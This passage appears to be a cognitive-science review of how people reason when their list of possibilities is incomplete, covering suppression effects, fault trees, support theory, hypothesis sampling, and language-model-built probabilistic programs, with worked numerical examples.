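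Their best evidence concerns *discounting*. Suppose rain and sprinklers are independent, each with a probability of 0.3, and either one makes the pavement wet. When someone sees a wet pavement, the probability that the sprinklers are on rises to 0.3 ÷ 0.51, or 59%. If she then learns that it is raining, it drops back to 30%, because the rain explains the water. Nilufa Ali and colleagues found that both children and adults lower their ratings in this way. In Stenning and van Lambalgen's logic, "the sprinklers are on" does not follow whether or not she knows about the rain, so the ratings should not differ. Stenning and van Lambalgen replied that people might infer "rain or sprinklers" by a separate, more deliberate process. Oaksford and Chater note that people would also have to assume it can't be both for the rating to fall.

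The evidence from autism research is less decisive. Stenning and van Lambalgen argued that the suppression task and several tests used in that research involve closed-world reasoning. One of these is the false-belief task, which tests whether a child understands that someone else can be mistaken. They predicted that autistic people would answer the suppression task differently from others, and an experiment confirmed this. Studies by Judith Pijnacker and colleagues in 2009 and 2010 also found that autistic participants had difficulty with exceptions.

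Oaksford and Chater answered with a 2005 study of *schizotypy*, a set of personality traits that resemble mild symptoms of schizophrenia. Among people who scored high on these traits, having many disabling conditions did not reduce acceptance of modus ponens or modus tollens, although thinking of alternative causes still reduced the fallacies. Oaksford and Chater reproduced this in a neural network by lowering one setting that controlled how strongly the units for disabling conditions responded. So difficulty with exceptions occurs in more than one group, and both theories can describe it.

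Oaksford and Chater also have far more data. They fitted their model to 65 studies of abstract inferences with 2,774 participants in all, and in 2016 they knew of no comparable test of the logic. This supports the probabilistic account as a description of how people respond to rules whose exceptions they can already think of, but it provides little evidence about what people do when the exception is new to them.

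Cariani and Rips explain suppression without abnormalities or probabilities. On their theory, "if p, then q" means that q is true in every situation under consideration in which p is true. At first people consider only typical situations, in which the library is open. After reading the second rule, they also consider situations in which the library is closed, so "she will be in the library" is no longer true in every situation in which she has an essay to write. Modus ponens remains valid as long as the range of situations stays the same. On this account, the students in Byrne's third group accepted a rule over a narrow range of situations and judged its conclusion over a wider one.

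Cariani and Rips tested the theory in two experiments, in which a total of 47 students each judged 48 arguments. In some arguments, they replaced the second rule with a simple "might" claim, such as "Alicia might have remembered her umbrella". They report that the results matched their predictions, and that suppression occurs even when the instructions ask only whether the conclusion must be true if the premises are. That makes it hard to dismiss suppression as people ignoring the instructions and guessing what is likely. But the theory takes "typical situations" as given, much as Stenning and van Lambalgen take "abnormal" as given.

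### How does an exception get onto the list?

Sakama's computer model converts rules into a logic program automatically and reproduces the effect of the textbook rule without help. For the opening-hours rule, the program withholds the conclusion only after Sakama rewrites "if she has an essay" as "if she has an essay and the library is open". It then gives the right result, but a person has already decided that opening hours are a condition and not another reason to go to the library.

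Oaksford and Chater made this their main question in 2016. One example in the exchange used the rule that Lisa wears contact lenses when she plays hockey. She is going to play, but has probably lost a lens. In Stenning and van Lambalgen's account, people hesitate to conclude that she will wear her lenses because a lost lens is on their list of abnormalities for the rule. Oaksford and Chater ask how someone whose list lacked a lost lens would know to add it on hearing about it. They also ask how people think of exceptions to a rule they have just read, since they can't have a list ready for it.

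Oaksford and Chater propose that people build a causal model of the situation and check whether the new circumstance would prevent the effect. Oaksford and Chater represent this model as a *causal Bayesian network*, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a probability attached to each arrow. Lisa cannot wear a lens she has lost, so the loss counts as an exception, whereas a new tube of toothpaste does not. They also argue that there is almost no sign of the supposed abnormality clause in the way people talk. This argument is weak, since speakers rarely attach probabilities to their rules either.

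The two approaches are closer than the argument suggests. Both treat causation as basic, and Oaksford and Chater cite a proof that a logic program with probabilities attached to its hypotheses can represent any Bayesian network with a finite number of values. The causal model better explains why a lost lens matters and toothpaste doesn't, but it can only test circumstances that someone has mentioned or the reasoner has remembered. The Ramsey test has a similar gap. Oaksford and Chater acknowledged in 2009 that nobody could yet write a complete procedure for it, because someone who supposes that p is true must also work out which of her other beliefs to change.

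## What do people do with possibilities missing from the list?

A causal model can show someone why a lost contact lens matters only if they have already thought of the lens. Psychologists have therefore given people incomplete lists of possibilities and measured how much probability they leave for the missing ones. In the best-known experiment, the list ended with a catch-all category for anything not listed.

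### A car that will not start

A *fault tree* is a branching diagram of the ways a system can fail. Engineers use them to estimate the risks of systems such as nuclear waste stores. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested one for a car that won't start. It had seven branches: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine, mischief and "all other problems". Smaller labels named particular faults, such as lights left on.

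In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) report a study in which students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch of a tree. Of these students, 93 saw the full tree, 29 saw one without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. The instructions warned everyone that the named categories probably did not cover all possibilities. Students who noticed what was missing should have given "other" the share it received on the full tree plus the shares of the missing branches.

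| Group | Missing branches | "Other" on the full tree | What "other" should have become | What people gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The first group of students moved only about 16% of the missing probability to "other", and the second group about 28%. The rest went to the branches they could still see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43% when the starting, ignition and mischief branches were removed.

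The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average. Thirteen of them saw the full tree and 16 saw the shorter one. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing probability to "other". But they still gave "other" less than half the probability it should have had, and the groups were small.

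This study compared people's estimates with those of other people who saw the full tree, not with how often cars really break down. The results therefore show that people's estimates depend on the diagram, but not which estimates are right. A second study, with students, found the same pattern, and also found that people who saw a shortened tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start at all. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting one branch into two made that kind of fault seem more important.

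Their explanation was *availability*, the tendency to judge something likely if examples come easily to mind. The tree brings the faults it names to mind, but not the others. A more charitable explanation is that the instructions described the branches as the "major deficiencies" that stop a car from starting, so a student who knew little about cars could reasonably infer that anything left out was minor. This explains the mechanics' judgments less well, because other mechanics who saw the ignition system on the tree blamed it for a quarter of all failures.

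Shimony and Earman recommended adding a catch-all to guard against an incomplete list. Here the list explicitly included one, but people still assigned it too little probability.

### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a general account of such results. In probability theory, two descriptions of the same event must have the same probability. Tversky and Koehler thought that people instead judge the descriptions, and that different descriptions of one event can call up different amounts of evidence. They called the strength of this evidence the *support* for a hypothesis, s. If exactly one of A and B is true, the judged probability of A is

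P(A rather than B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

*Unpacking* a hypothesis means naming some or all of its parts, as when "an accident" becomes "a traffic accident, a drowning, an electrocution or any other accident". Tversky and Koehler claimed that this generally raises its support. If so, when people compare two rival hypotheses, naming the parts of one should make it seem more probable and the other less probable.

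Suppose a car has exactly one fault, and any electrical fault is in either the battery or the ignition. The support figures below are invented.

| Hypothesis | Support for it | Support for its negation | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| An electrical fault | 5 | 5 | 0.50 |
| The battery | 4 | 6 | 0.40 |
| The ignition | 3 | 7 | 0.30 |
| The battery or the ignition | 7 | 5 | 0.58 |

The probabilities of the battery and the ignition add up to 0.70, but the electrical fault that they make up gets only 0.50. Psychologists call this *subadditivity*. The same fault gets 0.58 if a single question names both parts. The probabilities of each hypothesis and its negation still sum to 1, as Tversky and Koehler found in people's judgements.

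The excess arises because "not the battery" is a vague description. It covers the ignition and every fault that isn't electrical. These have a support of 3 and 5 when someone names them, but the vague description gets only 6. If the driver compared the battery with both named rivals, the probabilities would be 4/12 for the battery, 3/12 for the ignition and 5/12 for the other faults, which sum to 1.

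These judgements are open to a Dutch book. A bookmaker could sell the driver a ticket on the battery for $40 and one on the ignition for $30, and buy one from her on an electrical fault for $50, with each ticket paying $100 if it wins. Whatever the fault is, she wins exactly as much as she owes, so she loses the $20 difference in ticket prices.

The theory also fits the fault-tree results. When the ignition branch is removed, ignition faults become part of "all other problems", a description that makes people think of little evidence for them. Splitting a branch in two makes people think of more evidence.

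To rule out the explanation that people take the naming of a possibility as a hint that it matters, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. Nobody could take their own telephone number as a hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

Unpacking can also help people who have a catch-all but neglect it. In one exercise, 32 men with experience of planning searches judged how likely it was that a fictional missing man was somewhere outside the search area, which was the catch-all. Those who first considered five ways he could have left gave this a higher probability than those who first considered what could have happened to him inside the area.

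The unpacking principle does not always hold. In 1999 Hadjichristidis and colleagues found that students gave a *lower* probability to death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" than to death from "a natural cause", an effect called *superadditivity*. Support theory assumes that naming parts of a category never reduces the evidence for it, so it cannot explain this result.

### When do people look for more hypotheses?

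In these experiments, a researcher decides which possibilities to name, but in ordinary life people have to come up with their own hypotheses, and they usually produce few. *Hypothesis Generation* (Gettys, Manning and colleagues, 1980) reports on three years of research into the subject for the US Office of Naval Research. A related report, *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes*, divides the process into retrieving hypotheses from memory, checking that they are logically consistent and judging how plausible they are.

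Gettys and Fisher proposed in 1979 that people start this process when new data make their current hypotheses implausible. The food inspector does this, and the proposal suggests what might trigger the search that Wenmackers and Romeijn leave outside the probability model. But such a trigger cannot help a person whose wrong hypothesis fits the data well. If only one of the five dishes had tested positive, the inspector would have had no reason to doubt her strips, even if they were faulty.

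Shaklee and Fischhoff found a related habit in experiments summarised in Decisions and Designs' *Advanced Decision Technology Program Annual Progress Report* (1977). People looked for causes until they had a plausible explanation, then treated other possible causes as superfluous. It is reasonable to give the other causes less weight, as with the sprinklers after rain. But if someone stops considering them altogether, her view of what happened depends on which cause she heard about first.

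Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman reported in 2010 that people neglect alternative causes when they predict an effect from one cause, but not when they reason from an effect back to its cause. Suppose sprinklers wet the pavement 80% of the time when they are on, and rain independently wets it on 30% of days. With the sprinklers on, the chance of a wet pavement is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86, but someone who neglects the rain will say 0.8.

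In 2011, Fernbach and colleagues described the *weak evidence effect*, in which evidence for a weak cause makes people think the outcome *less* likely. Good evidence for any cause of an outcome should raise the outcome's probability, if only slightly. They proposed that people concentrate on the weak cause and fail to think of better ones.

### Sampling a few hypotheses

Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017), in *Where do hypotheses come from?*, tried to explain these results within a Bayesian framework. They noted that people often come close to the Bayesian ideal when a researcher supplies the hypotheses, but make systematic errors when they have to generate their own. They suggested that people approximate Bayes' rule by considering a small number of hypotheses one after another.

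Their main illustration is a doctor who considers eight diseases, four respiratory and four gastrointestinal. A patient may have any combination of them, which makes 2⁸ = 256 hypotheses. An exact calculation would have to add up prior times likelihood for all 256. Their procedure, which statisticians call *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, avoids the sum:

1. Start with one hypothesis.
2. Think of another, usually a similar one.
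3. Compare the two by their priors times their likelihoods. If the new one is more probable, move to it. If it is less probable, say a quarter as probable, move to it one time in four and otherwise stay.
4. Repeat this a limited number of times. The judged probability of a hypothesis is the share of steps spent on it.

These shares approach the exact posterior probabilities as the number of steps grows, but after only a few steps they depend on the starting point. Dasgupta and colleagues assume that people start from the hypotheses mentioned in the question or, if there are none, from one picked at random according to the priors.

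Suppose a doctor is judging whether a gastrointestinal disease is responsible for the patient's fever, nausea and fatigue. With the invented priors and likelihoods that Dasgupta and colleagues used, a cold alone is about a sixth as probable as food poisoning alone, but over 700 times as probable as stomach cancer alone. A doctor who starts from food poisoning and then considers a cold will therefore usually stay with food poisoning, and each such step counts towards a gastrointestinal disease. A doctor who starts from stomach cancer will switch to the cold at once, and may go on to other respiratory diseases.

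So the procedure gives a higher probability for "is it food poisoning, stomach flu or any other gastrointestinal disease?" than for "is it a gastrointestinal disease?", and a lower one for "is it gastroenteritis, stomach cancer or any other gastrointestinal disease?" It therefore produces both the inflated judgements that support theory predicts and the deflated ones that it cannot. It also reproduces the weak evidence effect. If the doctor hears that the patient's grandmother had stomach cancer, the probability of a gastrointestinal disease should rise very slightly, but the simulated judgement falls because the search now starts from stomach cancer, which is a poor starting point.

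People give a lower probability to hypotheses they think of themselves than other people do when shown the same hypotheses. On Dasgupta and colleagues' account, a person who has thought of two likely diseases has considered several others on the way, while someone who starts from those two tends to stay with them. The psychologist Derek Koehler found in 1994 that the difference disappears when everyone has a full list of the alternatives. The model reproduces this because, when there are few hypotheses, a person considers all of them regardless of the starting point.

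### Objects that begin with A

To test the account, Dasgupta and colleagues asked 59 people to imagine a friend looking at a scene that the participants themselves could not see. The friend named one object, such as a pillow, and participants estimated the probability that the scene also contained an object starting with a certain letter. For the letter A, one version of the question listed typical examples, such as an armchair and an alarm clock, and then included any other object starting with A. A second version did the same with odd examples, such as an arch and artichokes, and a third gave no examples. The researchers used a database of labelled scenes to estimate which objects tend to occur together.

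Typical examples raised the estimates and odd ones lowered them, as the model predicts. A second experiment, with 180 people, used the same examples with different first objects. A crosswalk and a cabin are typical of a scene with a road but odd in one with a sink, and the reverse is true of a cup and a coffee maker. The examples that were odd for a given first object again lowered the estimates, but the typical ones did not reliably raise them. An earlier study by Sloman and colleagues had found inflated estimates for only one question, about guns sold in hardware stores, where the example was a staple gun. The evidence that examples lower estimates is therefore more consistent than the evidence that they raise them, at least when the category has a clear boundary.

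If the errors come from too few steps, they should grow when people have less time or attention. In a third experiment, people had five seconds instead of 20, and in a fourth they had to remember three digits while they answered.

| Experiment | People | Steps that best fitted the answers | Hidden objects that best fitted the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds (first and second experiments together) | 59 and 180 | 230 | 6 |
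| 5 seconds | 62 | 170 | 3 |
| 20 seconds' task with digits to remember | 69 | 110 | 2 |

The number of steps fell as predicted. (A person who takes 230 steps considers far fewer than 230 hypotheses, because in many steps the person stays at the same hypothesis.) The results for inflation and deflation were mixed. When people had five seconds to answer, faster answers showed more inflation than slower ones but no reliable difference in deflation. When people had to remember digits, deflation grew compared with the first experiment and inflation did not reliably change. Dasgupta and colleagues describe the prediction as partially confirmed. They also let the number of hidden objects vary between experiments, which changes the correct answer as well as how people reach it. The good fit is therefore weaker evidence that the number of steps fell than it appears to be.

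### What the account assumes about the space

The procedure compares only two hypotheses at a time, so the doctor never needs the total probability of the evidence, which the inspector could not calculate because it depended on explanations she had not thought of. But the difficulty returns when the doctor turns steps into probabilities, because the shares of steps add up to 1 over the hypotheses she has visited, as though there were no others. An inspector who moved between "clean kitchen" and "dirty kitchen" would spend almost every step on "dirty kitchen" and end up just as certain as before.

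More steps would help only if her space included contaminated strips. Dasgupta and colleagues guarantee that the answer converges on the ideal one only within a space they fixed beforehand, the 256 combinations of eight diseases. A patient with a ninth disease would be diagnosed with the best combination of the eight, however long the doctor thought. In Perfors's terms, the model describes how hypotheses move from the latent space to the explicit one. The phrase "any other gastrointestinal disease" refers to diseases the simulated doctor already knows and could consider, but "all other problems" on the fault tree also covers faults the students had never heard of.

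The model therefore suits the mechanics, who knew about ignition systems but gave them too little weight. It also suits Dasgupta and colleagues' opening example, the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who tried circles and several other curves before he accepted that planets move in ellipses. Mathematicians already knew about ellipses, so Kepler's difficulty was in trying the right curve, whereas physicists before 1915 had no such familiar theory to find.

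The account also assumes that a person can compare any two hypotheses she visits, which requires a prior and a likelihood for each, at least up to a common factor. It must also specify which hypothesis comes to mind next. In the disease simulations, diseases of the same type bring each other to mind. In the scene experiments, Dasgupta and colleagues avoided a strong assumption by making every hypothesis equally likely to come up next. This is convenient but not very realistic for someone picturing a bedroom.

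People may use the evidence to decide what to consider next. *Grounding Compositional Hypothesis Generation*, a poster on how people form theories in an interactive task, compares two ways of using a grammar that generates hypotheses, like the grammars used for number concepts. A learner can draw hypotheses from the grammar at random and test them, though most will be wasted. She can also use the grammar to describe what she has just observed and build a hypothesis from that description. The second method needs fewer attempts and matched people's inferences better. A householder who finds scratches on the roof tiles could arrive at "something with claws" this way, without considering every possible cause of a noise.

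## Do people build a new probabilistic model for each situation?

Dasgupta and colleagues fixed their simulated doctor's 256 hypotheses in advance. A more radical proposal is that people have no complete hypothesis space. Instead, they build a small new model for each question from whatever seems relevant, and reason within it by the rules of probability. On this view, the householder's list of the cat and the wind was temporary, and psychologists have to explain how she put it together and when she should replace it.

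### Which beliefs matter?

*Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) turned this proposal into a working computer model. The paper begins with a weakness of ordinary Bayesian models, which can reason only about the variables their designers put in. Someone stuck in an unusual traffic jam, by contrast, can think of the weather, a public holiday or other people's driving without being given a list beforehand.

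In principle, she could condition on everything she knows. But even 30 yes-or-no questions have over a billion possible combinations of answers (2³⁰), and she has views on far more than 30. Nearly all of them have nothing to do with traffic. The difficulty of knowing which of one's beliefs bear on a question, without going through them all, is the *frame problem*. Wong and colleagues suggest that people get round it with two approximations:

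P(answer | question, all she knows) ≈ P(answer | question, the relevant part) ≈ P(answer | small model)

She calculates only the last of these probabilities. Wong and colleagues cite *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) as evidence that people's behaviour fits such approximations, but say this research explains little about how the mind arrives at the simpler model.

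### From a story to a program

Their test case is based on earlier tug-of-war studies by Noah Goodman, Tobias Gerstenberg and Joshua Tenenbaum, in which people read match results and judged the players. In the hand-written model for those studies, each player has two hidden variables, a fixed strength and an effort that varies from match to match, and the team that pulls harder wins. If a player who usually wins loses once, the model attributes the loss mainly to a lack of effort. It has no variable for an energy drink, so it cannot use the information that somebody drank one.

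Wong and colleagues had a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, write a new model for each story. They used Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024. In one story, Kay beats Avery in the first match but pulls a shoulder muscle. The system deals with it in four stages:

1. The language model translates each sentence and question into a line of code. One line states that Kay beat Avery in match 1 and pulled a muscle in that match. The code doesn't yet define what pulling a muscle does.
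2. The language model writes down relevant background knowledge in English, such as that muscle injuries are rare and weaken a player in later matches. It also lists which variables depend on which. It does this eight times, scores the eight versions for relevance, and passes on the best.
3. The language model turns this description into a *probabilistic program*, which generates imaginary tournaments by making random choices. The system keeps the first program that runs.
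4. The computer runs the program many times, discards every run that contradicts the story, and reads the answers off the remaining runs.

In the program for Kay's story, every player has a 5% chance of pulling a muscle in any match, and an injured player keeps 70% of her strength. Suppose in one run Kay has a strength of 60 and makes 80% effort. She pulls 60 × 0.8 = 48 if she is uninjured, but 60 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 33.6 if she is injured, and then loses to an opponent who pulls 40. Kay is injured in one run in 20, so the computer has to discard at least 95% of the runs.

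Oaksford and Chater had proposed that people use a causal model to check whether a new circumstance would prevent an effect. Wong and colleagues' system builds the causal model as well as using it.

### Three experiments on sport

In each of the three experiments, people read short stories about tournaments and answered eight questions about each story. The questions covered the players' lasting qualities (such as strength), their performance in particular matches, and the likely winners of new matches. Participants answered each question by clicking five times on a scale, so they could spread out their clicks if they were unsure.

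| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 78 | 80 | 20 |
| Stories | 18 | 18 | 9 |
| Sports | Tug-of-war, canoe racing, biathlon | Tug-of-war, canoe racing, biathlon | Tug-of-war, canoe racing |
| Background given | How the variables behave and combine | Only the names of the main variables | As in experiment 2, plus a new detail |

In one tug-of-war story, Peyton and Avery lost to Blake and Casey, Peyton and Blake lost to Avery and Casey, and Peyton and Casey lost to Avery and Blake. Peyton is the only player who lost every time, so Peyton is probably weak.

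In experiment 3, Wong and colleagues asked 20 other people to act as sports commentators and add a detail that would change their own prediction of a match. One wrote that a player's energy drink had just kicked in, and another that a player had hardly slept.

Wong and colleagues simulated ten participants for each story, each with its own program. They also tried hand-written models in experiments 1 and 2, and the same language model by itself, answering either immediately or after writing out its reasoning. Since people disagree, no model can match their answers perfectly. To find the *noise ceiling*, the best match one could expect, Wong and colleagues repeatedly split the participants into random halves and compared the two halves.

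In all three experiments, the programs' average answers generally matched people's about as well as the two halves matched each other. The spread of the answers matched about as closely. In experiments 1 and 2, the programs did about as well as the hand-written models.

The language model alone usually fitted worse. The gap was fairly small for tug-of-war, perhaps because the language model's training text included published tug-of-war experiments. It was larger for canoe racing, which has almost the same structure but was not taken from a published study. There was no clear gap for the biathlon, possibly because the participants knew little about the sport. The largest gap was in experiment 3.

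The language model alone tended to give too much weight to surprising results. In one canoeing story, a racer's teams kept losing to the same rival, but the racer beat that rival once. People still judged the racer weaker than average, but the language model rated the racer as strong.

### How open were the stories?

Experiment 3 is the most relevant to the closed-set argument, because the new details introduced variables that the hand-written models lacked. But the story mentioned the injury or the energy drink, so the judges didn't have to think of these possibilities themselves. The experiment therefore shows how people use a new possibility, but gives little evidence about how they would come up with one.

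Wong and colleagues also narrowed the range of details by keeping only nine of the 81 comments they collected. They left out remarks about general conditions such as rain and chose comments that each described one event or fact about one athlete. This makes the stories comparable but removes the details that would have required the greatest changes to a model.

The language model also had help, since for each story it saw worked examples from the other sports, and in experiment 3 these included examples with added details. Even so, Wong and colleagues had to supply ready-made functions for "before", "after" and "during" before it could handle comments such as one about an athlete who was fast until he rolled his ankle in match 4. It was good at recombining primitives but poor at inventing them, so the dispute between Carey and Piantadosi about where primitives come from applies to this system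 too.

The human data were noisy, which makes the noise ceiling easier to reach. The programs also gave almost the same answers whether the background was full or sparse, whereas people's answers about canoe racing changed more.

Wong and colleagues expected newer language models both to answer such questions better on their own and to write better programs. The largest test with newer models, *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers only the first prediction. It gave 258 published experiments on everyday reasoning to 50 language models released between April 2024 and April 2026. Larger models matched people's average answers better, but the best R² on text experiments was 0.59, against 0.93 between halves of the human participants. In 15 of the experiments, the average answers of 521 new participants matched the original averages with an R² of 0.84, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.62.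 So noise in the human data cannot explain much of the shortfall.

It may therefore still help to have a program do the calculation. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gives another reason to do this. Language models from several families and years updated probabilities inaccurately when they answered without a reasoning stage, and more accurately with one. But neither study shows that newer language models would write programs that resemble human thinking more closely.

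### Do people build as they go?

A good fit doesn't show that people build models on demand. A defender of large hypothesis spaces could say that every program the language model wrote was already in the latent space, and that participants merely made one explicit. The experiments did not compare the two accounts, and it is hard to see how answers to such questions could distinguish them.

Other studies look for evidence of the construction process itself. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (2026) compares models in which people fix a simplified picture of a scene in advance with one in which they add to the picture as they simulate what will happen. The model with gradual additions better predicted what people remembered after planning a route through a grid and after predicting physical events. This supports gradual construction, though the objects people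 added were ones they could already see.

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied mistakes on the ARC puzzles. In these, a person sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The researchers had a language model edit a few lines of a correct program until it reproduced a person's wrong answer, which worked for 49% of 7,402 wrong attempts. On one set of puzzles, the edited programs were 19% shorter than the correct ones, compared with 5% when the researchers used the same procedure on correct answers. People therefore seem to settle for rules that are too simple.

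In about 21% of the wrong attempts that the programs reproduced, the program gave the right result for some but not all of the examples the person had seen. A Bayesian who considered only exact rules would drop any rule that contradicts an example, however simple it is. These people apparently did not. In many of these cases the program fitted the examples at the top of the screen, as though the person had checked those and stopped. This evidence is indirect, because a program that produces the same wrong answer may not be the rule the person had in mind. Over three quarters of the reproduced answers came from programs that fitted none of the examples.

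People may also build only part of a model for each situation and keep the rest fixed. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) used a language model to fill in the details of a model of another person's mind from a description of the situation. The fixed part assumed that people's beliefs agree with what they see and that people act efficiently to reach their goals.

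### Is choosing a model a Bayesian step?

Each program uses a closed set of alternatives. If Kay loses because the rope is greasy, a program without a variable for the rope will attribute the loss to low effort, weakness or an injury, however many more matches it is given. When there is news of an energy drink, the language model writes a different program rather than raising the drink's probability from zero in the old one. On this proposal, the critics are right that conditionalisation cannot add possibilities, and conditionalisation happens only within a model.

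A Bayesian might try to bring the choice of model back under the same rule by treating the models themselves as hypotheses. Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, does this for statisticians who can describe a problem in words but have no time to write a formal model. A language model writes many programs for the same problem, and the system combines their answers, giving each program a weight by Bayes' rule:

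P(program | data, description) ∝ P(program | description) × P(data | program)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is how likely the language model is to write that program, and the second is how well the program predicted the data.

Suppose we apply this procedure to the food inspector's problem, and the language model writes ten programs. Nine include only clean and dirty kitchens as possibilities, and one also includes contaminated test strips, with a probability of 1 in 1,000 per visit.

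| Program | Copies | Probability of five positives | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean or dirty kitchen | 9 | 0.00016 | 55% |
| Also allows for contaminated strips | 1 | 0.00116 | 45% |

In the tenth program, contaminated strips again have a probability of 86% after five positives. Weighting this by 45% gives about 38%, the same figure the inspector got earlier from a single list with a prior of 1 in 10,000, which is one tenth of 1 in 1,000. Averaging over programs is therefore ordinary conditionalisation on a larger space, which is also closed. If none of the ten programs had included contaminated strips, the probability of contamination would have stayed at zero.

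The prior is also odd, because how often a language model writes a program need not reflect how probable the program's assumptions are. *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant* (2026) mentions the objection that a language model may express some hypotheses in many forms and so give them extra weight. The calculation is still correct for that prior, but it is doubtful whether anyone should use that prior.

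*Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) addresses the assumption that one of the candidate programs is adequate. It replaces the Bayesian weights with stacking, which weights models by how well their combination predicts. A statistician who uses stacking still conditionalises within each model, but no longer does so to choose between models. Stacking needs enough observations to test predictions on, so it cannot help a householder who has heard one noise.

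### Standards for building a model

Even if conditionalisation doesn't govern the choice of a model, some choices may still be better than others. Wong and colleagues judge a model by its usefulness, so a reasoner should pick the one that best balances accuracy against the effort of calculation. *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) describes the wider idea of *resource-rationality*, that people should be judged by how well they use limited time, memory and attention.

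This is a sensible standard, but a person can't easily apply it. Suppose allowing for the weather would change a team's chance of winning from 0.70 to 0.71, while allowing for an injury would change it to 0.40. Only the injury is worth including. But to know this, she has to work out the answer with and without each factor, which is the work a small model was supposed to save. The frame problem therefore remains, because she still has to decide which models to compare.

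In Wong and colleagues' system, a language model uses learned associations to score descriptions for relevance, without calculating what difference each variable would make. People may also rely on quick associations. If so, we should judge their reasoning by whether the process usually brings up the factors that matter, not by a single choice. By this standard, a householder who sees raccoons on the bins every week but forgets to consider them has reasoned less well than one who moved in yesterday and doesn't know about them, although both did the same calculation correctly.

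People also need to know when to build a new model. Wong and colleagues' system is given the whole story before it writes a program, and they leave cases where information arrives bit by bit to later research. The system has no step like the inspector's, when a result is so improbable under her model that she looks for another. Vehtari's practice of checking each model against the data would be a natural addition.

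After rebuilding the model, she has to set new probabilities. If a surprising result gave her the idea for the new factor, she could count that result twice, as Sterkenburg and de Heide warned. Wenmackers and Romeijn's advice avoids this if she can judge how probable the factor was before the result. The 5% chance of injury in Kay's program is a probability of this kind. But the program allows any player to be injured, so Avery's later defeats may now have an explanation other than weakness. Some old credences should therefore change, and simple reverse Bayesianism would be the wrong rule for carrying them over.

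Separate models can also contradict each other. Suppose the householder gives a strong wind a probability of 0.4 when she wonders about the noise, and 0.2 when she decides whether to bring in the washing. A bookmaker could sell her a ticket that pays $100 if the wind is strong for $40 in the first case and buy it back for $20 in the second, and she would lose $20 whether or not the wind was strong. Wong and colleagues claim only that people are coherent within a situation. To be coherent across all situations, a person would have to compare every model with every other, and she doesn't have time for that or for conditioning on everything she knows.
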